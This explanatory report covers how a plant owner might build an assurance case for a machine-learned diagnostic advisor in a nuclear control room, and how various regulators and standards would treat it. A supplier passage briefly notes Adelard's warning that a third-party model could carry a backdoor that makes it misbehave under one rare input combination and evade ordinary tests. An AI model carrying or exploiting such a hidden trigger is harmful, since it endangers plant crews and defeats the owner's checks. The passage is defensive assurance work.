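AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of an assurance case that covers the learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the argument. The right-hand column shows how the stages apply to the example advisor.

| Stage | What the team does | For the example advisor |
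|---|---|---|
| Scope | Takes the safety requirements that fall on the component from the analysis of the whole system | Do not send the crew to the letdown line procedure during a tube leak |
| Requirements | Turns these into measurable performance and robustness targets | A limit on wrong names for each event, including with one failed sensor |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data, and keeps separate sets for development and verification | Tube leaks at every power level, with working and dead monitors |
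| Learning | Chooses and trains a model, and records the reasons for each choice | Two middle layers of 64 units, with the results of the rejected alternatives |
| Verification | Tests the model on data that its developers have not used, and attempts proofs where they are feasible | Randomly drawn accidents; a proof of stability under instrument error |
| Deployment | Integrates the model, checks it in the real system and monitors it | Replays, shadow running and the runtime monitor |

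Teams go back to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem. If the dead-monitor tests fail at verification, the cause is in the data, and perhaps also in a requirement that did not cover failed sensors.

At the data stage, Adelard would split the claim that the data are adequate into three: that they are relevant, that they have integrity, and that they are sufficient and complete. The example advisor's 500 tube leaks might be relevant and have integrity if they come from a suitable simulator and are labelled correctly. But they are not sufficient and complete, because none includes a dead exhaust monitor, and a single claim of "good data" could have hidden that gap.

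The University of York designed AMLAS for autonomous systems, in which the model's output leads fairly directly to an action. An advisor's output goes first to operators, who decide how to act on it. The system's owner can therefore use AMLAS to organise the evidence about how often the advisor is wrong, but has to add claims about what operators do with its answers.

### A case for the example advisor

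The top claim is that using the advisor does not raise the risk of a wrong crew action at this reactor. The claim covers one software version and one operating domain. The advisor and the limits in the table are invented. A defeater is a finding that shows a claim to be false or removes the reason for believing it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The advisor and its monitor display a wrong event on at most 2% of demands | Random simulator runs; replays of plant recordings | The simulator may get the timing of radiation readings wrong | A recording in which radiation arrives minutes later than in the simulator |
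| 2. Crews follow at most 20% of the wrong answers they see | Trials with scripted wrong advice | Reliance may grow with use | A higher rate in a repeat trial a year later |
| 3. With correct advice, crews misdiagnose at most 0.5% of events | Faster diagnosis in trials with the advisor | Faster crews may not be more accurate | Crews who open a procedure sooner but choose the wrong one as often |
| 4. False diagnoses during ordinary alarms lead to almost no wrong actions | Shadow running; hazard analysis | Crews did not see the advice during shadow running | A crew that isolates healthy equipment in a trial |
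| 5. Sub-claims 1 to 4 stay true | Change records; checks for drift | Someone may change the plant without telling the advisor's engineers | A change that nobody assessed |

The argument needs a calculation to get from these sub-claims to the top claim. Suppose the panel also shows no diagnosis in 5% of events, and crews without advice misdiagnose 1%. The share of events that crews misdiagnose with the advisor installed is then

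0.02 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.93 × 0.005 ≈ 0.92%

This is just below the 1% for crews working alone. The comparison depends on three assumptions, each of which needs its own support: that crews keep their unaided skill, that the events without advice are no harder than average, and that mistakes made with the advisor do no more damage than other mistakes.

The result also relies on best estimates. If the 20% came from a trial in which ten of 50 crews followed the wrong diagnosis, the true rate could be as high as 34%. The total would then be about 1.2%, and the top claim would be false. To allow for that, the owner would have to show that the advisor displays a wrong event on no more than about 1.4% of demands, which takes 213 clean demands, as in the first example.

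Sub-claim 3 is harder to support. Measuring such a small fall in misdiagnoses directly would take thousands of runs, so the owner has to rely on diagnosis times instead. Yet the top claim can't hold without this sub-claim, because if correct advice did not reduce crews' errors, any wrong answers that misled them would make the plant worse off.

Sub-claim 4 exposes a gap in the earlier comparison of crews with and without the advisor, which counted only real events. The invented shadow run also produced about 20 false diagnoses a year. At two events a year, the margin between 0.92% and 1% is only 0.0017 errors a year. To stay within that margin, crews would have to take a wrong action on fewer than one in about 12,000 false diagnoses, which no trial could show. A better argument would rest on the procedures. If each one requires the crew to confirm the fault on an independent instrument before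 isolating anything, a false diagnosis should delay the crew but not lead to a wrong isolation.

The doubts also add up, so if the owner is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A reviewer should not accept this case yet, and can say exactly which evidence is missing.

### When two pieces of evidence share an assumption

Sub-claims 1 and 3 both rely on runs in the same simulator, although the evidence for one comes from testing software and the evidence for the other from watching people. If radiation reaches the exhaust monitor too soon in the simulator, as in the earlier example, crews in the trial can confirm a tube leak on the radiation display. At the plant, they would not have that reading when the advisor named the wrong leak. This error would undermine both sub-claims, and the runtime monitor may fail as well if engineers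 set its time limits from the same simulator.

Suppose each of the two kinds of evidence has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the causes were unrelated, both would be misleading 1% of the time. If 8 of those 10 percentage points came from errors in the shared simulator, both would be misleading about 8% of the time.

The team can find such overlaps by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and looking for repeats. For example, the reliability runs, the crew trials and the monitor's settings all depend on the simulator's radiation delay being right. The team should then check the delay in another way, such as against a plant recording of a small radiation release.

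Training and test data can also omit the same cases. In the weld project described by ONR, the developers trained and tested their models on images of each type of defect, with no normal images in either set. The test therefore could not measure how often the models report defects in sound welds.

### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service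 was safe anyway.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases also point out that bias affects every route to approval, including checklists, and that critics can at least challenge an explicit argument. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and want authors to search for defeaters and record them, as in the last column of the example advisor's case.

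They also favour weighing evidence by how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the advisor does not rely on a single instrument to tell the two leaks apart. A test on ordinary leaks might have a 95% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, so a pass raises the assessor's confidence only to 81%. A test with a dead exhaust monitor might have a 95% chance of passing if the claim is true but only a 20% chance if it is false, so a pass raises confidence to 95%. A team looking for reassurance could run hundreds of tests on ordinary leaks and learn very little about whether the claim is true.

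These replies are good, but they do not remove the incentive behind the bias. The owner usually pays for the case and wants approval, so the people writing it may record only doubts they can easily answer. I would have a separate team write the case against the advisor, with access to all the data and no stake in the installation date. There is little experimental evidence on whether recorded doubts make reviewers less biased.

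### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

British nuclear regulators already ask for two assessments of safety software, which ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) describes as a "two-legged" approach. The first, production excellence, means showing that the developers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the commissioned system, with accepted design practice, quality management and tests of every function. In the second, independent confidence-building measures, a separate team thoroughly checks the finished software, how the developers produced it and their test programme.

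In its 2021 report, Adelard found three ways to read the pairing. Suppose the independent team discovers that the example advisor's training records contain no dead monitors.

| How the two legs combine | What the discovery means |
|---|---|
| Each leg shows on its own that the software is fit for purpose | The owner has lost one of two supports |
| The first leg shows fitness, and the second probes its weak points | The second leg has done its job, and the owner must repair the first |
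| The first leg covers only the process and its products, and the second shows fitness | The main support has gone |

The regulator's guidance does not attach specific claims to either leg, so it is hard to judge how serious a gap is or how much less evidence a less critical system needs.

Learned systems weaken both legs. Developers follow good practice because each stage of ordinary software development catches faults from the stage before. Adelard doubts that this works for most trained models, since nobody can trace a design decision through to the weights. Good practice in machine learning also changes quickly. Independent checkers can still use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to show that the advisor's twenty or so lines will not crash. For its 7,564 learned numbers, they depend largely on testing the advisor from the outside. The 2021 report for ONR also raises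 the question of how to check a specification embedded in the training data.

In its 2026 route map, Adelard therefore suggests considering finer-grained claims, arguments and evidence, and assurance based on a system's properties, in place of the pairing. "The independent team approved the advisor" would become several claims, such as "it answers within five seconds" and "it does not name the letdown line leak while the building monitor reads normal". A gap in the evidence would then weaken the claim about a particular property.

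The owner could also choose the kind of independence each claim needs. A second team protects against the first team's habits of thought, but it adds little support for sub-claim 1 if it uses the same simulator. For that sub-claim, the owner needs an independent source of data more than independent people.

The suggestion is part of a research programme, and nobody has yet shown at a plant that it works for a control-room advisor. Making claims finer also doesn't supply missing knowledge, and the 2021 report acknowledges gaps in the theory and evidence that link checking techniques to system properties. Under British policy, an owner is still expected to provide both legs, so it would have to present its evidence under those headings as well.

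### Deciding what to retest after a change

An assurance case describes the advisor and the plant on a particular date. To identify later changes, the owner needs a complete record of the training and test data, the training program and its settings, the final weights, the threshold, the monitor and the panel as they were on that date. The owner should also keep the order of the training records, because Adelard notes that even this can significantly affect the resulting model.

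The two British reports of 2026 seem to disagree about how much revalidation a change requires. ONR found in its sandbox that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends a proportionate impact assessment. Assessors would ask whether the change affects the system's inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or downstream safety functions. Adelard expects any change to the inputs of the training process to require complete revalidation of the trained model. The two positions are compatible if assessors first check whether any weight has changed. If one has, the tests of the old network no longer apply directly; otherwise, the assessors can work out which evidence the change affects.

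| Change | What may differ | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any of the advisor's answers | All tests and proofs of the network; the monitor's settings; the count of clean demands; crew trials if it makes new kinds of mistake |
| Faster exhaust monitor | Timing and noise of one signal | Sensor audit; replays and simulator runs with the new timing; the monitor's time limits |
| New steam generators | Normal readings, and the accuracy of the simulator | Simulator validation, then every result that relied on the simulator; probably retraining |
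| Update to the software that runs the network | Rounding and speed | Comparison of old and new scores; response times |
| New panel wording | How crews interpret the advice | Operator trials |
| Installation at a second reactor | Almost everything except the software | The plant evaluation, and a fresh look at the whole case |

The software update can be quick to assess. Engineers run 100,000 stored sets of readings through the old and new versions and compare the scores. If no score differs by more than a millionth, the diagnosis can change only where a score lies within a millionth of the 0.7 threshold. The margin in the proof about instrument error also covers a difference this small, because the proof used a limit of 0.84 where about 0.847 would have been enough.

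The evidence for an advisor can become invalid even if the network's weights stay the same. After the owner replaces the steam generators, the network still gives the same answer to the same 40 readings, but a tube leak now produces different readings. Adelard says the owner needs to update the advisor if the old training and test data no longer represent the plant. Retraining may introduce new errors, so the owner may need to review the hazard analysis again.

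Some changes are unplanned, such as sensor drift. The response depends on the cause. If engineers recalibrate the sensor and replays give the expected answers, the old evidence applies again. If the plant has aged, they have to revise the operating domain and test the advisor on recent recordings. Until they finish, they should hide the affected advice and go back to shadow running.

The supplier should not approve its own update. For the example advisor, an engineer who did not train the new version could sign the impact assessment, and someone from operations could confirm that the panel and procedures still match. A named manager at the plant would then release the version, with the previous one ready to restore. The same rule should apply to a language model. Replacing the model should count as retraining, and a new document library should require new retrieval tests. ONR also suggests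 starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience grows. A retrained advisor could run in shadow for some months before crews see its answers.

### What to ask of suppliers

A plant owner that buys an advisor remains legally responsible for the plant's safety. ONR expects such owners to be "intelligent customers", with enough skill of their own to judge a product and understand how it fails. It says this skill is currently limited in the nuclear sector, and warns that suppliers may resist sharing data or model details because these are commercial secrets.

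The assurance case helps the owner decide what to ask the supplier for. A supplier might offer a test score of 99%. To use it in sub-claim 1, the owner would need to know which events the test contained, whether records from the same accident appeared in both training and testing, and how many earlier versions failed. Without those details, the score can't support a claim about this reactor. The owner's own tests could only partly replace knowledge of the training data, because the testers wouldn't know which conditions the supplier left out.

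Some suppliers build on a model that another company trained. According to Adelard, such models often lack a record of where their code or data came from and could contain a backdoor, a flaw that makes the model misbehave in specific circumstances. Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor that responds to one rare combination of readings.

The owner should settle the terms for updates before signing the contract. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of every update, list what changed, and share its test results, including failures. It could also give the owner the right to refuse an update and keep the old version. ONR wants updates to be secure and traceable, so the owner should also be able to confirm that the file it installs is the one the supplier tested.

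The advisor may not be worth buying if it needs frequent revalidation. Adelard advises owners to consider this during development, because revalidation may be feasible only for systems that rarely change. Suppose the plant is modified at every refuelling outage, 18 months apart, and each modification requires a full revalidation that takes six months. Crews would then have an approved advisor for only 12 months in every 18. Engineers could do some of the work beforehand on an updated simulator, but they can't test the advisor on recordings from the modified plant until it is running again.

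## What regulators and standards require

An owner with a finished assurance case still has to satisfy the law. None of the regulatory regimes compared here sets a test score, a number of failure-free demands or a number of crews tested at which a learned control-room advisor becomes acceptable. Their binding rules mostly concern the plant, its safety equipment and its operators, so the owner has to work out what those rules imply for software that only gives advice.

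| Regime | What binds the owner | What is guidance | Evidence the owner has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plants | NRC regulations and the plant's licence | Regulatory guides and staff documents | A written evaluation of the change; documented verification and validation if the software is safety-related |
| British nuclear plants | Safety law and site licence conditions | ONR's assessment principles and technical guides | A safety case showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
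| International nuclear bodies | Nothing | Principles, reports and exercises | None |
| European aviation | Certification rules for aircraft and some air traffic equipment | The aviation agency's AI guidance | Objectives that depend on the AI's role and the harm it could do |
| Functional safety | Nothing, unless a law, licence or contract cites the standard | IEC 61508 and its AI supplements | Failure-rate targets and prescribed development techniques |
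| North American grids | Mandatory reliability standards | Industry guidelines | Records that operators assess the grid and check their data |
| EU AI Act | The Act, if the advisor is high-risk | Commission guidelines and technical standards | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight and measured accuracy |

### American rules and the eight gaps

The NRC licenses plants and does not normally certify operator aids as products. Section 50.59 of its regulations has long let owners change a plant without prior approval, provided that the change meets none of eight criteria. One criterion is more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. The owner has to keep a written evaluation, which inspectors can read and dispute later. (A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so the details may change.)

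An owner might conclude that the example advisor meets none of the criteria because crews confirm every diagnosis on independent instruments. The advisor could then enter service without NRC approval. The owner's conclusion would be hard to defend at a plant whose safety analysis relies on the crew isolating a leaking steam generator by hand. If the owner classed the advisor as safety-related, the NRC's quality-assurance rules would also apply. Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff accept for meeting the rules, but an owner may propose and justify another.

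In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether these rules could accommodate AI. The NRC says the assessment covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The report by its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, came out in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide allowed for that use, and whether it gave reviewers enough guidance to evaluate it. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. The right-hand column applies these categories to the example advisor.

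| Gap category | Potential problem in the guides | Bearing on the example advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | They assume that a person performs a task | Little, since the crew still act |
| Special computations | They give too little help in judging calculations made with AI | Little, since its scores feed no safety calculation |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Their lists of systems to test may omit AI | Direct: nobody may have to test it before start-up |
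| Habitability under autonomous operation | They protect the crew's air and limit their radiation dose, which matters less if AI runs the plant | None |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | They expect people to do this work; this category has the most guides | Little, unless its sensor checks replace a technician's |
| Software for safety-related applications | They suit software in general but may need an AI supplement | Direct, if the owner classes it as safety-related |
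| Radiation safety support | They reserve some tasks for certified professionals | None |
| Training and human factors | They leave open how training should change when AI takes over tasks | Direct |

The count of 71 gaps is a poor measure of the problem for an advisor, because many of the gaps arise only when AI replaces a person. The three categories that apply directly to an advisor concern what to test before start-up, how to check the software and how to prepare the crew.

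The institute found few conflicts in the regulations themselves, because most of them require an action without specifying who must take it. The exceptions include calculations of emergency core cooling and of how readily metal fractures, for which the regulations require physics-based models. The example advisor performs neither calculation. The institute suggested new general guides on issues shared by many existing ones, instead of amending 71 guides.

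Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, took a similar view in early 2025, describing the existing regulations as fairly flexible while the agency looked at more concise requirements for AI (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). An NRC working group then considered the institute's recommendations. Four of these called for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and testing and documenting AI calculations. The dead exhaust monitor would be a fair test of guidance on the first three.

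*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, September 2025) sets out nine options that the group discussed. The group preferred five kinds of document, none of which would bind an owner: a technical report, a research letter, interim guidance for NRC reviewers, a desk guide for staff, and one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It ranked four options lower: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on standards from professional bodies, changing nothing, and writing new regulations.

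The research letter may help owners of advisors most. It will report on a tabletop exercise in which the NRC and Argonne and Sandia national laboratories work through the safety analysis of machine-learning software that monitors the condition of equipment. The agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include a review of the draft report in March 2026. Equipment monitoring is easier than diagnosing an event for a crew, but a published example would at least show what NRC staff regard as a complete evaluation.

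Much of the NRC's other AI work concerns the agency's own use of the technology. Its *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* is about that use, as is a project with French and German organisations on software that helps regulators analyse event reports. In late 2026 the NRC still described updates to its guidance as a possibility.

The agency has also begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the two terms refer to the same technologies. The new term therefore covers the example advisor but adds no requirements.

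### British goals and the route map

British law sets goals and leaves the method to the owner. An owner must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Site licence conditions are also binding. One requires the owner to grade modifications by their safety significance, and allows the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to block the most significant ones until it consents. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles are guidance for its own inspectors.

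This legal test compares the advisor with other measures as well as with a crew working alone. In the example of the dead exhaust monitor, an owner could install a second one, which would help crews with or without an advisor. If that cost less and prevented more misdiagnoses, the owner could hardly justify the advisor on safety grounds alone.

ONR concluded from its 2026 sandbox that the goal-setting framework suits AI. It found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems for welds and waste would be incompatible with existing rules. However, ONR based this conclusion on limited information about proposals still in development, and does not present it as a formal regulatory position. One of the project's aims was to speed up deployment.

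Like the sandbox systems, the example advisor learns a single task from labelled data and stays fixed after training. But in some of the sandbox proposals, other steps in the work would catch some of the AI's errors, while a crew diagnosing a leak under time pressure may have no other step that would catch the advisor's errors.

According to ONR's summary of research it commissioned, researchers have so far been unable to find suitable ways to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. They also found significant challenges where workers interact with AI. Yet they concluded that owners could deploy AI in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR now sees signs that a suitable system design may be enough in some of these applications.

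These findings are consistent if conventional equipment limits the harm from a wrong answer. A rule that withholds the letdown line diagnosis while the building monitor reads normal would provide some of this protection for the example advisor. It would not help if a wrong diagnosis passed the rule at a plant where only the crew can isolate the leak, so the negative finding still applies to an advisor in that position.

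The route map that Adelard updated in March 2026 divides the work into three overlapping phases.

| Phase | Timescale | Main results expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 years | Research into gaps, a draft framework for regulation, and a survey of what industry wants to use |
| 2 | 1–5 years | Updated assessment principles; the first AI accepted where little depends on its reliability |
| 3 | 3–10 years | Owners can justify critical systems and systems that work with people, including AI in control rooms |

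Counted from 2026, the third phase would run from 2029 to 2036. These dates are very uncertain. Adelard drew up the first version of the route map in 2021, and five years later it judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of Phase 1. It expects the pace to depend on how much industry wants AI and how fast research proceeds. Political support is growing. In March 2026 the government accepted a recommendation for a national programme to increase the use of digital technology, including AI, in the nuclear industry.

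Some control-room software might arrive before Phase 3. Adelard's examples of systems that could pose minimal safety risk include tools that draw operators' attention to particular alarms and chat programs that assist operators. An owner could plausibly claim minimal risk for a tool that only highlights an alarm already on the screen, but less easily for one that names a procedure.

### The principles paper, the IAEA and RegLab

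The 2024 principles paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) considers an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance in any of the three countries. The regulators state that no specific standards exist for such a system. They would expect the owner to find the closest existing standards, identify where these do not fit, and add measures to cover the gaps.

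For the example advisor, the paper's annex lists IEC 61771 on validating control-room designs, IEC 61226 on classifying systems by importance, and IEC 60880 or 62138 on nuclear software. The software standards would apply well to the advisor's twenty or so lines of code but poorly to its learned numbers. The owner could partly address this problem with the conventional rule about the building monitor. IEC 63435, published a year later, does not solve it.

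The three regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit on that probability for any system. But the owner would have to convince the regulator that the simulated demands represent real ones, and the regulators are right that testing alone can't provide that assurance. An owner who convinced one country's regulator might still have to convince another's, since each may carry out its own assessment.

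The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not license plants, so its advice binds an owner only if a national regulator adopts it. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of the IAEA's Nuclear Energy Series, not its safety standards. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes it as a broad introduction to current uses, the management of AI over its lifetime, data, explanations and the human interface. As of April 2026, the IAEA was preparing another document, on safety and security.

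RegLab, run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, is an international version of the British sandbox. Its first exercise concerned a hypothetical program that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. Participants wrote a problem statement, developed a use case from it, and drafted a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and the environment. They then examined all three in workshops. According to the agency's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists attended one of the workshops in Toronto in October 2025.

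Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's International RegLab Project concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety consequences are high. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that they wanted measurable, auditable justifications and data that represent the plant well. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they preferred to have fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output, or to use the AI only to supplement a conventional analysis. They insisted most on separate and varied barriers when considering the use of AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits.

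RegLab tested no software, so its findings are informed opinion. They probably understate what an owner would need for the example advisor, because an anomaly detector only alerts the crew to something odd, while the advisor directs them to a procedure. The participants, who included regulators and suppliers from several countries, discussed a mock safety case in detail but still lacked standards for verifying and validating AI, and they asked for them.

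### Aviation, functional safety and grids

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to providing a usable list of evidence. The second issue of its AI concept paper, from 2024, sorts applications by how people and software share the work: Level 1 applications assist a person, and Level 2 applications team up with one. The example advisor would fall into Level 1B, which covers help with decisions. The paper sets numbered objectives for the operating domain, data, training, explanations and human factors, and applies fewer of them where failure would do less harm. An applicant can therefore see which evidence is missing, but must still propose and justify most numerical targets.

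In November 2025, EASA formally proposed to turn this approach into detailed specifications with accepted ways of meeting them. A joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324) was still a draft at the end of 2025. An owner should check whether either text is final before relying on it.

Aviation is also clearer about when a regulator must approve an advisor. EU rules introduced in 2023 require EASA to certify equipment that air traffic controllers use to keep aircraft apart. An advisor built into that equipment would need a certificate, whereas one in an American reactor control room might need only the owner's evaluation.

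IEC 61508 is the main general standard for functional safety, the field that covers equipment that prevents harm by working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act only occasionally, each level has a target range for the probability of failure on demand. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to the upper end of each range.

| Safety integrity level | Target chance of failure on a demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence in the upper end |
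|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An owner can't claim a level from the number of demands alone. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can calculate its failure rate from parts data. Software faults are present from the start, so the standard instead prescribes development techniques that become stricter at each level. Many of these techniques, such as tracing requirements to code, do not work for a model's learned parameters. In process plants, the related standard IEC 61511 lets an owner claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system. A refinery would struggle to justify a larger claim for an advisor.

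ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses the mismatch by sorting AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, other known methods can fill the gaps in those standards. Class III has no adequate methods yet. The example advisor might be in Class II where conventional equipment limits the harm, and in Class III where only the crew's judgement limits it. The report contains no requirements. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, but it too was a draft at the end of 2025.

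Grid operators in North America must follow the standards of NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's bulk power system. These standards require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to have a process for dealing with poor data or analysis. They cover the assessments and the people responsible for them, but include no test that a learned model must pass. Grid operation has longer experience with learned forecasts than nuclear power does, but no better acceptance criteria.

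### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The example advisor would probably qualify at a power station in the EU, because a wrong diagnosis could lead the crew to isolate the wrong equipment during a radioactive leak.

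The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but only if the system poses no significant risk and does not materially influence the decision. An owner would struggle to claim this exemption by arguing that the advisor only prepares information for a human decision, because the advisor's whole purpose is to influence the crew's choice of procedure. A program that forecast the cost of spare parts would be a much better candidate.

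| Where the advisor works | How it could become high-risk | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or grid control room | As a safety component in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Refinery | As a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Air traffic control | Mainly through separate aviation law | Depends on that law |

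The first date was 2 August 2026 until an amending law, which took effect on 27 July that year, postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An advisor already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Lawyers could dispute whether retraining counts as such a change, so an owner who plans regular updates should not count on this exemption.

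The Act requires the supplier to manage risks, check that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is a reason to test crews with deliberately wrong advice. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a figure. For infrastructure systems, the supplier generally assesses its own compliance, so "high-risk" does not mean an outside body has certified the advisor.

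### Whether any regulator has certified one

No nuclear regulator appears to have certified a learned diagnostic advisor for control-room use. In April 2026, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) knew of only limited examples of AI in nuclear operations, particularly for functions related to safety. In the United States, the lack of a public approval is weaker evidence that no plant uses such an advisor, because an owner may be able to install one without the regulator's prior approval.

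The nearest precedent for machine-learned advisors is sensor monitoring. Dennis points to earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning, including NUREG/CR-6895, which reviews software that estimates what an instrument should read from the readings of other instruments. The method helps engineers find instruments that have drifted. A technician can check the result by calibrating the instrument, but a control room crew may have to act on an advisor's diagnosis before anyone can confirm it.

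The proofs about the ACAS Xu prototypes did not certify them, and the NERC standards do not require anyone to certify the model behind a grid forecast.

### Whether goal-based rules are enough

Regulators have good reasons to prefer goals to detailed rules. ONR argues that a framework based on outcomes can accommodate new technology sooner, because detailed rules take time to mature. A fixed rule could also lead a regulator to accept the wrong system. If the law required 95% accuracy, the example advisor would have passed with the 98% it scored in its plant evaluation, even though it recognised only nine of 20 tube leaks. A regulator judging whether the risk is low enough can take the missed leaks into account.

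The objection is that nobody can tell in advance what answer will satisfy the regulator. Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. Adelard found many published principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, but very little on how to apply them to a particular system. It wants researchers to break each principle into claims and state what evidence would support them.

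A rule can permit an advisor without specifying how much evidence is enough, so two inspectors can correctly apply the same goal of not raising the risk and reach different decisions. In the assurance case, the best estimate is that crews misdiagnose 0.92% of events with the advisor and 1% without it. One inspector might accept the advisor on that estimate. Another might reject it because the upper limit from the crew trial puts the rate with the advisor at about 1.2%.

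Better guidance would therefore specify the form of the evidence before setting any pass mark. It could require separate results for each event, tests on accidents not used in training, a stated confidence level, and trials in which crews are given wrong advice. Those requirements would suit advisors with very different consequences and would have exposed the tube leak problem. Pass marks could still vary from plant to plant.

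Until such guidance exists, an owner can ask the regulator to discuss the criteria before testing begins. According to Dennis, the NRC has already found early meetings and shared drafts useful. For the example advisor, the owner and regulator would first settle whether the 1% benchmark applies to the best estimate or to the upper confidence limit, since that determines how many crews the owner has to recruit.
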